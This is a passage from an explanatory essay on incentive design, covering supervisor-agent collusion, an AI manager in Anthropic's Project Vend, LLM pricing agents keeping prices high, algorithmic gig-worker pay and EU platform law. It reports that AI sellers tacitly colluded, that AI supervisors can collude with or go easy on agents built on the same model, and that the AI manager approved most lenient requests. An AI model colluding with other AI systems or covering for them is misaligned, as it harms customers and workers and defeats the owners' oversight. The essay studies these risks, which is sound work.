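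A designer can avoid much of this conflict by committing to how the rules will change and tying the changes to things the agent can't influence. For example, the employer could promise the courier a bonus of five-eighths of a parcel's value, which she can't affect. If that value fell to $4, the bonus would fall to $2.50, which would still cover her effort.

The designer could also base targets on the average results of a large group. With 100 couriers, an extra parcel from one courier raises everyone's next target by only 0.01 and costs her 5 cents, so each would deliver 30 parcels on the first day. Everyone's target would then rise to 30, leaving each courier with $210 after subtracting the value of her effort. Each would have $230 if they all held back, so this method works only as long as they don't agree to do that.

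Waiting before using new information also helps, as it did for the designer that delayed its response to agents' reports. Suppose money is worth 10% less to the courier for each day it is delayed. If delivering an extra parcel earns her $3 now but leads to a harder target that costs her $5 five days later, that loss is worth about $2.95 to her today, so she still gains by delivering it. A five-day delay is therefore enough if the harder target lasts for one day. A permanent increase would cost her more and require a longer delay, during which the designer would be working with old information.

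Agents may be able to enforce the designer's promises if they can see how it treats others. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) studies an employer that deals with many agents and gradually learns their abilities. If it exploits one agent who has revealed a high ability, the rest can refuse to reveal theirs. The risk of losing that information partly restores the employer's ability to commit. This deterrent depends on every agent seeing the broken promise, which is unlikely if an AI designer sets each agent's terms privately.

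Another compromise is to fix the form of the rules and let the designer learn a single number. Daskalakis and colleagues show that in a second-price version of their auction, the seller can learn a good fixed entry fee over many rounds instead of calculating a new one from each set of bids. Average revenue is guaranteed only to eventually reach at least 1/28 of the best possible, and the guarantee assumes that bidders are truthful in every round. A bidder who expects to return may bid low to keep future fees down, for the same reason that the courier holds back parcels.

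## How can a designer collude with agents or with other designers?

A seller who makes a secret deal with one bidder gains at the other bidder's expense. An AI designer could make a similar deal, at its owner's expense, with the agents it manages. It and a rival designer could also reach an understanding that harms customers or workers.

### An owner, a supervisor and an agent

The standard model comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985). An owner can't see how well an agent works, so it hires a supervisor to find out and report. In one example, a production engineer checks a sample of a worker's output for faulty pieces. The engineer can hide some of the faults he finds but can't invent any, because the worker would ask to see them.

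If the engineer and the worker can't exchange favours, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the owner can base the worker's pay on the engineer's report. But if the worker can secretly pay the engineer, the two can agree to hide faults and share the extra pay. Tirole shows that if these payments lose no value in transfer and the owner has no other information, the owner gains nothing by hiring the engineer. He calls the payments hidden transfers, and the agreement behind them is called a side contract.

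Suppose the agent has a hidden gain of 10, such as pay for hours it didn't work, and the owner can recover this money only if the supervisor reports the evidence. The agent will pay a bribe of up to 10 to prevent the report, but disguising the bribe wastes 20% of it, so the supervisor receives at most 8. The owner therefore has to pay the supervisor at least 8 for an honest report, which leaves the owner at most 2 each time the supervisor finds evidence.

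A contract with this reward is collusion-proof, which means the supervisor and the agent can't both gain from a side contract. The owner loses nothing by paying the reward instead of letting the bribe go ahead. If the agent pays a bribe of 10, the supervisor receives 8, 2 is wasted, and the agent is left with nothing. A reward of 8 leaves both in the same position, and the owner keeps the other 2. The owner would keep 5 if half of the bribe were wasted, but nothing if the supervisor received all of it, because the reward would then have to be 10.

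The owner may be able to get the reward back by lowering the supervisor's basic wage. If half of all inspections produce evidence, the reward of 8 is worth 4 per inspection on average, so a supervisor who didn't mind risk would accept 4 less in wages. Tirole thinks most human supervisors are too risk-averse for this to work.

Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added a case to the model in which the agent pays the supervisor not to inspect. Suppose an inspection takes effort worth 1 to the supervisor. The agent expects to lose 5 on average from an inspection, so it will pay 5 to prevent one, of which the supervisor receives 4. The supervisor would earn only 3 on average by inspecting, so it takes the bribe. To prevent this, the owner has to raise the reward from 8 to 10 and again keeps nothing. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the owner can ignore this kind of deal if inspections are cheap and likely to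 produce evidence.

### Reports that nobody can check

Stopping collusion is harder if the supervisor can invent evidence as well as hide it, because the supervisor and the agent can then send whichever report brings them the most money in total, regardless of what happened. An AI supervisor that writes appraisals in prose may be closer to this case than an engineer whose evidence is a box of faulty parts.

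*Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows that such a supervisor can still be useful if it doesn't know everything about the agent. In the paper's model, the agent knows its own production cost but the supervisor has only a rough indication of it, so they have to bargain without full information. Suppose the agent's hidden gain is equally likely to be 10 or 4, and the supervisor receives any bribe in full. It can demand 4 and always get it, or demand 10 and get it half the time, for an average of 5. It therefore demands 10, and half of the deals fall through, which benefits the owner.

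A more accurate supervisor isn't always better for the owner. A supervisor that knew the agent's cost exactly would never lose a side deal with the agent by asking for too much. The two would then act as a single party, and the supervisor's reports would be as useless to the owner as those of a supervisor that knew nothing. This is a concern when the supervisor and the agent are copies of one AI model, because a copy may be unusually good at predicting what the agent will accept.

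Many AI designers set their agents' pay directly instead of reporting to an owner who sets it. In the model of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, an owner who delegates in this way, paying only the supervisor and letting it hire the agent on its own terms, does as well as with the best collusion-proof contract for both. But they prove this for only two levels of cost, and they cite a model with a different pattern of information in which the owner does better by dealing with both directly.

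Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, reach the opposite conclusion when the agent's effort, rather than its cost, is hidden. If all the money goes through the supervisor, the supervisor sends whichever report pays it the most, and the owner learns nothing. The supervisor is useful only if it starts before the agent chooses how hard to work and the owner pays both of them more when the project succeeds. The supervisor then has a reason to promise the agent fair treatment, because the promise makes the agent work harder, whereas an auditor who arrives after the work is done has no such reason.

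### Threatening to hide good work

A reward for reporting offenders can harm the innocent. If a police officer earns a bonus for every driver caught running a red light, a guilty driver will find it harder to bribe the officer. But the officer can threaten to report an innocent driver who doesn't pay.

*Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) studies the conflict between preventing bribery and preventing extortion. In its model, the supervisor can hide evidence alone but needs the agent's help to forge it. If the owner pays the agent a bonus of 10 for evidence of hard work, the agent and the supervisor can forge that evidence when an inspection is inconclusive and take 5 each.

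The owner could prevent this by paying the supervisor 10 for admitting that an inspection was inconclusive. But a supervisor with real evidence of hard work would then earn 10 by hiding it and nothing by reporting it, so the supervisor could demand the agent's whole bonus for telling the truth. Paying the supervisor 10 for evidence of hard work as well would make forgery profitable again.

The owner can stop both abuses by giving the agent the bonus even when the inspection is inconclusive and paying the supervisor nothing. The agent then has less reason to work, because shirking without getting caught also earns the bonus.

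| Owner's approach | Agent's income with proof of work | Agent's income without proof either way |
|---|---|---|
| Use an honest supervisor | 10 | 0 |
| Pay a corrupt supervisor 10 for an "inconclusive" report | 0 | 0 |
| Give the agent the bonus in both cases | 10 | 10 |
| Tolerate bribery | 10 | 5 |

With a corrupt supervisor, the owner pays out 10 in both cases whichever approach it takes, so it does best by tolerating bribery, the approach that most favours an agent with proof of hard work. A bribe takes half of a bonus that the agent hasn't clearly earned, whereas extortion takes money from an agent who has earned it. Khalil and colleagues prove that the best contract never allows extortion but may allow bribery, provided the supervisor's inspections are accurate enough and the agent can't bargain to keep the whole bonus.

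This conflict disappears when the supervisor and the agent can't forge evidence even by working together. The owner then doesn't need to pay for "inconclusive" reports, so the supervisor gains nothing by hiding good work. Extortion is also less of a problem when agents have good alternatives. A courier who depends on one platform would be more vulnerable to extortion than one with several offers of work.

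### What could replace a bribe between AI systems?

People often repay favours without money. In Tirole's examples, workers repay a friendly foreman by not striking or complaining, and defence contractors hire officials they have dealt with. AI systems could have similar reasons to protect each other.

A shared reward could take the place of a bribe. If an AI supervisor's training reward includes half of its agent's score, the supervisor gains 5 by hiding a false gain of 10. Neither system has to propose a deal or send anything. The owner can offset this by giving the supervisor more than 5 for an honest report, and a training reward costs no money. But a large reward for finding faults could teach the supervisor to make false accusations, as with the traffic police.

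Training two systems together could have a similar effect. If approving each other's work raises both systems' rewards, both may learn to do it without any agreement. Tirole argues that side contracts are easier to enforce in long relationships, which helps explain why some organisations rotate their supervisors. An owner of AI systems can go further and erase their memory after every task, but this wouldn't remove a habit they had learned in training.

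A supervisor may also be lenient because it runs on the same model as the agent and makes the same mistakes. This isn't collusion, since the supervisor gets nothing in return, and neither did the orchestrators that favoured cheating coders. To tell whether a supervisor is colluding, an owner could make it impossible for the agent to return a favour. A colluding supervisor would then have no reason to protect the agent, but one that makes the same mistakes would still be lenient. The remedies also differ, because a reward for reporting faults can outweigh a bribe but may do little if the supervisor doesn't recognise the fault.

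### An AI manager in a real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which one AI managed another. In its second phase, a version of Claude named Claudius ran small shops for Anthropic's staff. The company gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, partly to stop it from giving unwise discounts and free items. Cash set sales targets and wrote in one message that all financial decisions needed its approval.

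After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash rejected over a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the entire revenue from a sale. The business started to make money, but Anthropic suggests that this may have happened despite the new manager. Claudius also received newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, so the manager's effect is hard to isolate.

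The evidence suggests leniency rather than collusion, because customers received the benefits and Anthropic reports no favour that Claudius did for Cash in return. Both ran on the same model, and Anthropic suspects that many of their problems arose because training to be helpful led them to act like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

They also shared a blind spot unrelated to generosity. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts. A manager built on a different model might have caught the problem, but Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with one, so we can't tell how much of the leniency came from using the same model and how much from a helpfulness that most current models share.

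### Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

Designers can also collude with one another. Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them 2 per unit. A shop that charges p while its rival charges q sells 14 − 2p + q units. If each shop sets its price independently for a single round, both charge 6, but their combined profit is highest when both charge 8. The table shows one shop's profit.

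| | Rival charges 6 | Rival charges 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges 6 | 32 | 40 |
| Shop charges 8 | 24 | 36 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, but the shops can escape it if they compete repeatedly. Each can charge 8 as long as the other does, and go back to 6 for good after any price cut. A shop that cuts its price gains 4 once and then loses 4 in every later round. Cutting doesn't pay if the shop values profit in the next round at least half as much as the same profit now.

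Baumann and colleagues' planner, which rewarded players for cooperating, could produce the same outcome if its total included only the shops' payoffs. Raising both prices to 8 would increase that total, although customers would pay a third more.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates from experience the reward from each action in each situation. After enough training, they responded to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually raised them again over several rounds. Critics doubted that this would happen in real markets, because such programs need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them.

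Language models need no such training to collude. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told pairs of models in plain language to maximise long-term profit. After each round, the models saw both prices and their own sales. Nobody told them to avoid price wars or that their rival was also an AI. They quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level.

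Small changes to the instructions had large effects. When the opening paragraph repeated that long-term profit was the goal, the two sellers together earned nearly as much as a monopolist could. When it mentioned that a lower price could sell more units, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. An owner could therefore raise prices by accident with a harmless-looking instruction. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

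High prices alone don't prove collusion, just as Cash's approvals don't prove a side contract. A model might be bad at finding the competitive price. Fish and colleagues therefore examined how the sellers reacted to each other, and found a pattern consistent with punishing low prices and rewarding high ones. They also rewound some simulations and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars at least partly caused the high prices.

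AI sellers can also divide a market among themselves. Language models did this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they chose how much of each of several products to sell.

### How easily does this collusion break down?

Most of these experiments paired similar sellers, while real competitors may differ in their goals, data and software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such differences matter. Most of the sellers used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. "Patient" sellers were told to maximise profit over a longer period than short-sighted sellers were.

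| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data about its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

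These results support the basic theory. A short-sighted seller gives less weight to future punishment, and a seller that can't see a rival's price cuts can't respond to them. Differences in ability didn't help customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, customers still paid 8% too much, slightly more than when the sellers had unequal data. Keppo and colleagues nevertheless say that this pairing prevents collusion, because the two never settled into a stable arrangement.

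Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high when firms used different pricing agents, so mixing software doesn't reliably prevent collusion. Giving the sellers different instructions might work better. In Keppo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini, a smaller closed model, responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, but a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to give such instructions.

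Evidence from real markets is less direct. Keppo and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues (2024), who found that algorithmic pricing raised profit margins only when all local competitors adopted it. If the software were just better at finding what customers would pay, a single adopter should have gained too, so the finding suggests that competition was reduced. It doesn't show whether the programs were punishing price cuts.

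### Could rival wage-setters do the same?

In theory, two AI systems that set wages could keep them low in the same way. Suppose an hour of a courier's work is worth 12 to each of two delivery companies. A company that pays a wage of w while its rival pays v attracts 2w − v hours of work. The competitive wage is 8, at which each company gets 8 hours and earns a profit of 32. If both pay 6, each gets only 6 hours but earns 36. If one company then goes back to paying 8 while the other still pays 6, the first earns 40 and the second earns 24.

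These profits are the same as in the pricing example, so the companies can keep wages low with the same threat of returning to competition. The couriers' total pay falls from 128 to 72.

No published experiment appears to have tested this with rival AI wage-setters. The closest evidence comes from first-price auctions, where Fish and colleagues found results similar to those for prices. Bidders resemble employers competing for a worker because both gain by keeping their offers low. The resemblance is partial, because an employer that pays too little may also lose workers to other industries or get less effort from those who stay.

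Employers may also have more trouble seeing each other's wage offers than shops have seeing each other's prices. This secrecy could protect workers, much as unequal data helped customers in Keppo and colleagues' experiments. The protection would be lost if employers shared pay data, for instance through a common software supplier. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, targeted this kind of information-sharing.

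## What happens where algorithms already set people's pay?

Ride-hailing and delivery companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign their tasks, set their pay and dismiss them. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The company chooses the algorithm's objective, and outsiders have to infer it from the pay that results, whereas anyone can read the AI Economist's welfare formulas.

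### How a platform sets an offer

When Uber came to the UK, it charged passengers by distance and time and kept a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%, so drivers earned more when passengers paid more. In early 2023, Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The system uses the route, the time, the chance that the passenger or driver will cancel, and other factors that Uber hasn't disclosed. Uber had moved drivers in California to a similar system the previous autumn.

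Dubal (2023), in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, describes two tools that Uber uses to set drivers' pay. "Surges" raise pay in busy areas, and "quests" offer a bonus, such as $50 to $200 for completing 100 rides in a week. Drivers told Dubal that surges differ between people in the same area, that not everyone gets the same quest, and that rides arrive more slowly as they approach the target. Only Uber's records could confirm the slowdown, but the company would have a motive for it, since a driver who stops at 98 rides gets no bonus.

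Little is publicly known about how the software learns. In February 2024, Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was targeting trips to drivers based on their preferences and behaviour, with the aim of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". The remark doesn't reveal what score the system is designed to raise. *FairFare* (2025), a study of US drivers' records, reports that Uber doesn't announce when or where its pricing models change, and that its website says it may test prices in ways it hasn't described. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the system learns by trial and error, like the AI Economist's planner, or feeds predictions into a formula that people wrote.

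### What drivers' own records show

The best field evidence comes from the UK, where people have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used this right to collect the records of 258 Uber drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers.

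How much hourly pay changed depends on what counts as work. Uber counts only the time between accepting a job and dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend waiting for a job, and the UK Supreme Court upheld its view in 2021. Average pay after inflation fell 14% by the tribunal's definition, from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. It fell 3% by Uber's definition, from £37.01 to £35.91. Both sets of figures are before drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

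The two results differ because drivers spend time waiting for jobs. The averages imply that drivers spent roughly 60% of their working time on jobs before the change and 53% after it. Uber doesn't pay for that waiting time, so a long queue of idle drivers gets passengers faster service at almost no cost to the company. The learning agents that could pay each other for free had a similar incentive to ignore the cost of their payments.

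Uber had said that its share of fares was stable, and on average it was. The mean share per trip stayed at 25%, although the median rose to 29%. Yet the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. (The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic, and neither figure subtracts Uber's other costs.)

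These findings are compatible because Uber now takes a larger share of expensive trips. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another pays £30. If Uber takes 25% of each fare, it keeps £2.50 and £7.50, or £10 in total. If it takes 10% of the smaller fare and 40% of the larger one, its average share per trip is still 25%, but it keeps £1 and £12, or £13 in total. An auditor who checked only the average percentage would miss this increase.

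### Winners and losers among drivers

Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Average hourly pay for the whole group fell from £18.52 to £17.07. These figures don't appear to be adjusted for inflation, so the real fall was probably larger.

The two groups had earned similar amounts before, and Binns and colleagues found no clear difference in their hours or experience. The drivers who did better accepted a somewhat larger share of the trips they were offered. Uber's software might reward drivers for accepting trips, or drivers might accept more trips when the offers are better.

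Drivers who joined after the change earned more than those who had worked throughout. This could be because the company pays newcomers well to attract them and then pays them less once they have settled in, similar to the free-fall contracts described earlier. It could also be because newcomers worked at busier times. The study didn't test either explanation.

Binns and colleagues also trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 details, such as distance and time of day. Models trained on trips from 2022 predicted pay in 2023 very poorly, which suggests that drivers' knowledge of which jobs pay well had become much less useful. But models trained on trips from 2016 or 2017 still predicted pay in 2023 fairly well, so the failure may partly reflect a change in how Uber recorded fares in 2022.

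The study has other limits. The drivers volunteered, perhaps because they already had complaints, and they were a small fraction of the UK's 100,000 Uber drivers. The study also had no comparison group, and demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed over the same period. The records are good evidence of how Uber divided fares after 2023, but weaker evidence that dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay.

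### American records and Uber's reply

US studies generally report that Uber keeps more, but they rely on fewer drivers. *FairFare* collected data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers between 2017 and 2024 and found that Uber kept 30% of what customers paid. If those payments include tips, as seems likely from the figures, Uber kept about 34% of the fare before tips. NELP (2025), a US group that campaigns for workers' rights, cites a Columbia Business School study in which Uber's share rose from about 32% when the company introduced upfront pricing to 42% by the end of 2024.

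In June 2026, Len Sherman of Columbia Business School published an analysis of nine years of records from three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, who had completed about 50,000 trips. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* reports that Uber kept more than half the fare on some rides, compared with 15% to 20% a decade earlier. Three drivers are too few to establish a national average.

Uber disputes these estimates and reported an average share of 21% for the third quarter of 2025, according to the news aggregator FeedBagel's *Uber's take rate exceeds 50% in some cities, driver study finds*. Different definitions can explain part of such a gap. Suppose a fare is £20, but Uber gives the passenger a £2 discount and pays the driver £14. Binns and colleagues would count £6 as Uber's share, because Uber chose to give the discount. In the weekly averages it shows UK drivers, Uber subtracts discounts,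 so it would count only £4. It also subtracts some fees paid to third parties. To settle the dispute, researchers would need the fare, the driver's pay and every deduction for a large random sample of trips, and only Uber has that data.

### Is personalised pay discrimination?

Dubal uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for paying people different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using formulas that keep changing and draw on detailed data about location, behaviour, supply and demand. The term also covers decisions about who gets which job, since these affect hourly earnings. She compares the practice to price discrimination, in which a shop charges each customer as much as they will pay. A platform might similarly pay each worker as little as they will accept.

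In a test described by WFDD (2023), two brothers who drove for Uber opened their apps in the same room. They saw nearly identical jobs, but Uber offered one of them slightly more, and neither could find out why.

Dubal objects to the method of calculation as well as to low pay. She cites a 1909 case about miners whose employer paid them by the weight of coal left after a screen removed the smaller pieces. The US Supreme Court, though often hostile to labour laws at the time, upheld an Arkansas law that required companies to weigh the coal before screening it. The miners knew about the screen, whereas drivers can only guess how the software calculates their pay.

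The case for flexible pay is that it brings drivers to where passengers need them. When a concert ends and 100 people want a ride home, a fixed rate may attract too few drivers, while higher pay attracts more. This justifies varying pay by time and place, but not making different offers to two people in the same room. There is a separate economic argument for that.

Suppose Amir will drive a passenger for £8 or more, Bea for £12 or more and Carlos for £16 or more, and each passenger will pay £20. If the company has to offer everyone the same amount, it makes the most profit by offering £12, which Carlos refuses. If it knows the least each driver will accept, it can offer each of them that amount and hire all three.

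| | Same pay for everyone | Personalised pay |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | £12 each | £8, £12 and £16 |
| Trips | 2 | 3 |
| Company's profit | £16 | £24 |
| Drivers' gain above the least they would accept | £4 | £0 |
| Total gain | £20 | £24 |

Personalised pay raises the total gain by making an extra trip possible, so even a designer trained to maximise total surplus would choose it. But the company gets the whole increase and also takes £4 from Amir. Whether the practice is acceptable depends on how much weight the drivers' share deserves, which the size of the total gain doesn't determine.

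It isn't clear how closely real platforms resemble this example. If Uber's software simply cut the pay of people who accept low offers, drivers with high acceptance rates should have done worse in the UK data, but they did slightly better.

### A system that serves its owner

Of the three kinds of misalignment described at the start, these platforms most resemble the one in which a system does what its owner wants but works against the interests of the people it pays. If Uber wants more profit from each hour of driving and its software delivers it, the software's training hasn't failed.

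Faulty measurements can also go uncorrected when they cost the owner nothing. Dubal describes cameras in Amazon's delivery vans that penalised drivers when other cars cut in front of them. The small firms that employ these drivers could lose bonuses as a result. The mistake saved Amazon money, so judging a system on cost alone would create no incentive to correct it.

### What European law requires

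The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put its rules into national law. When the facts suggest a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Most of the directive's rules on algorithms also protect the self-employed, and they explicitly cover software that sets the price of individual jobs.

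Platforms have to tell workers which kinds of decision their software makes or supports, what data and main parameters it uses, how much weight each parameter has, and how a worker's own behaviour affects the result. They have to provide this information by the first working day and before changes that affect working conditions. They also can't process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or predict whether someone will join a union. Workers have further rights over individual decisions:

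| Decision | What the platform has to do |
|---|---|
| Any decision made with the software, such as the pay for a trip | Explain it, provide a person to discuss it with, and answer a request for review within two weeks |
| Refusing to pay for completed work | Also give written reasons by the time the decision takes effect |
| Restricting, suspending or closing an account | Also have a human make the decision |

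Software can therefore still set pay without a human approving each offer. The rights to an explanation and a review also don't cover people who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation, which may leave out some self-employed people.

The directive requires platforms to disclose the aim of their monitoring systems, but the disclosures it lists for decision-making systems don't include the objective they maximise, the passenger's fare or the platform's share. A driver might learn that location and acceptance rate affect an offer without learning that the software chose the lowest offer she was likely to accept. Courts can order platforms to hand over relevant evidence, including confidential information. Platforms also have to give workers a private way to contact each other, which would make it easier to compare offers as the two brothers did.

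Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian summary of EUobserver's reporting. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law, and Malta and Cyprus already had rules on the employment status of platform workers. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. France had said it would be late.

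Existing law gives regulators some power. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. But a dismissal is easier to identify than an unfairly low pay offer.

### The American contrast

US law has focused more on minimum pay than on how software calculates pay. Fordham Law News reports Dubal's view that personalised pay is legal in the United States if it doesn't violate minimum-wage or antidiscrimination laws. Those laws mainly protect employees, and platforms usually classify their drivers as independent contractors. Dubal also cites a study co-written by Uber's chief economist, which found that women driving for Uber earned about 7% less than men, even though Uber didn't use gender to calculate pay or assign rides.

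California's Proposition 22 guarantees drivers 120% of the local minimum wage, but only for the time they spend on jobs. If the minimum wage is $15, the guarantee is $18 an hour, so a driver who spends half of each hour waiting is guaranteed only $9. The platform can therefore meet the guarantee while keeping many drivers idle. A Colorado law instead requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a ride before they accept it.

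Making drivers employees would not end personalised pay either. Equitable Growth, a US research organisation, says platforms could still use individual bonuses to influence employees' behaviour. Dubal proposes a ban on personalised pay, which workers could not sign away. Equitable Growth asks whether such a ban should cover all digital bonuses or allow those a company offers consistently to everyone. The narrower ban would still let platforms raise pay for every driver near a concert. In the example with three drivers, it would give Amir back his £4, but Carlos's passenger would have no ride.

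## Does every overseer need another overseer?

Under the European directive, a driver can ask a platform to review a decision that its software made. Since the platform carries out the review itself, the driver may want a regulator to check the platform, and a court to check the regulator. If each could gain by neglecting its job, it isn't obvious where the checking can stop.

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband set over his wife. About five centuries earlier, a character in Plato's *Republic* had called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Juvenal's worry can be written as an argument:

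1. Rules need someone to enforce them.
2. Every enforcer has interests of its own and can gain by letting people break the rules.
3. An enforcer who can gain in this way will do so unless another enforcer prevents it.
4. No chain of enforcers is endless.

The last enforcer in any chain therefore has nobody to fear and may as well take bribes. The enforcer below then has nobody to fear either, and so on down to the people the rules were meant to bind. Nobody disputes that chains are finite, so anyone answering the argument has to reject something else on the list.

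### Where Hurwicz stops the chain

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) distinguishes the legal game, which contains only the moves that the rules allow, from the true game, which also contains forbidden moves that people could make. In a second-price auction, the best legal move is to bid what the item is worth to you, but the auctioneer can also invent a bid to raise the price. Hurwicz argues that an equilibrium enforces itself only among legal moves, in reply to economists who call it self-enforcing because nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. Enforcement succeeds when forbidden moves are less attractive than legal ones in the true game.

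Some rules need no human enforcer. A car park can install a device that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. The cryptographic auctions described earlier work similarly, since a bidder can't alter a sealed bid. Hurwicz considers such devices perhaps the least important answer, and somebody still has to install and maintain them.

He puts more weight on people he calls intervenors. Their ethical standards rule out corruption, and they have enough power, money or respect to discourage it in others. He thinks such people are rare but do exist, and gives the example of judges who honestly try to apply the constitution. An intervenor near the top of a chain of overseers discourages corruption among the officials below, because they fear being caught by someone honest.

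A chain of overseers can also stop without an intervenor. Suppose police officers are corrupt and so are the elected officials who supervise them. Voters can remove those officials and have a reason to, since voters are the people the police should be protecting. Self-interest can also lead unelected officials to stop corruption. In one case Hurwicz describes, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Higher judicial officials ended this with a sting operation, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

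These cases show that a finite chain of overseers can work, but Hurwicz calls his evidence "casual empiricism" and suggests Prohibition as a case where enforcement failed. His successful cases also depend on someone discovering the corruption, because voters can't remove an official for something they never hear about.

### Rules that hold because people expect them to

A strict standard of enforcement would require that obeying the rules be best for each person whatever the others do. Hurwicz doubted this was reasonable, because a law-abiding person may have little reason to stay honest when everyone else is cheating. In *Fundamental theory of institutions*, Roger Myerson (2009) proposes a weaker standard, under which obeying only has to be best when everyone else obeys.

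Suppose three officials can each take bribes worth 4. Under the rules, they must dismiss any colleague who takes bribes or ignores a colleague's bribes, and dismissal costs an official 10. If the other two keep the rules, an official who takes bribes gets 4 − 10 = −6, so each does better by staying honest. If the other two are corrupt, nobody enforces the rules, and an official who takes bribes keeps the 4. The officials therefore meet Myerson's standard but not the strict one. They need no fourth official above them as long as each expects the other two to be honest.

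An earlier paper, Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, uses a game to show how such expectations can form. Strangers sit in a circle, and each writes down one player's name. If they all write the same name, everyone gets $100, except the person they named, who gets $200. Otherwise they get nothing. Before they write, someone walks in and puts a crown on one player's head. The players may well all write that player's name, although the crown doesn't affect the payments. But if each player instead received $100 whenever anyone wrote that player's name, they would all write their own names and ignore the crown.

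A written law can work much like the crown. Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, call laws "cheap talk" because words on paper don't change what a judge or jailer can physically do. Judges and jailers act on a law because they expect others to punish them if they don't. Shared expectations can also override a law. During the Second World War, the United States imprisoned Japanese Americans and took their property despite a constitutional guarantee, and the courts allowed it. Connecticut banned contraceptives for many years, and almost everyone ignored the ban. A laboratory experiment by Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021), in *Republic of Beliefs*, suggests that an anti-corruption law isn't enough alone, especially where enforcement is weak.

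Myerson's account removes the need for an endless chain of overseers, but it doesn't guarantee good rules. He notes that a society can settle into a pattern where bullies claim everything and everyone else gives way, because resisting a bully who won't back down only makes things worse.

### What it costs to keep officials honest

In the example with three officials, a corrupt official was certain to be caught. Myerson draws on a 1974 paper by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler to address uncertain detection. If an official can gain G by abusing power, and others would discover the abuse with probability p, the official must stand to lose at least G/p. If the gain is 100 and the chance of discovery is one in five, the potential loss must be at least 500. Powerful officials may therefore need very large rewards.

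An organisation could recover this cost by selling the job, or by taking a deposit that it returns when an honest official retires. But then the leader gains by convicting honest officials and selling their jobs again.

Myerson addresses this in a model of a ruler and a governor. The ruler can't see whether the governor is corrupt, but can see crises in her province. Suppose there is one crisis a year on average under an honest governor and three under a corrupt one, and corruption is worth 10 a year to the governor. To deter corruption, the ruler must reduce the future pay she is owed by 10/(3 − 1) = 5 after each crisis. If the governor could also get 20 by rebelling, the ruler must always owe her at least 25, so that a crisis never leaves her with less than 20.

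If a crisis occurs when the ruler owes an official 27, the penalty should reduce this to 22, below the minimum of 25. The ruler's best plan is to hold a trial that restores her to 25 with a probability of 88% and otherwise dismisses her with nothing, which also averages 22. But the ruler can sell a vacant office, so he would rather dismiss her every time. Other high officials, whom he oversees, therefore have to oversee him by witnessing the trial. If they saw him cheat her, they would stop trusting his promises to them, and could turn corrupt or rebel.

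### Giving the monitor the profits

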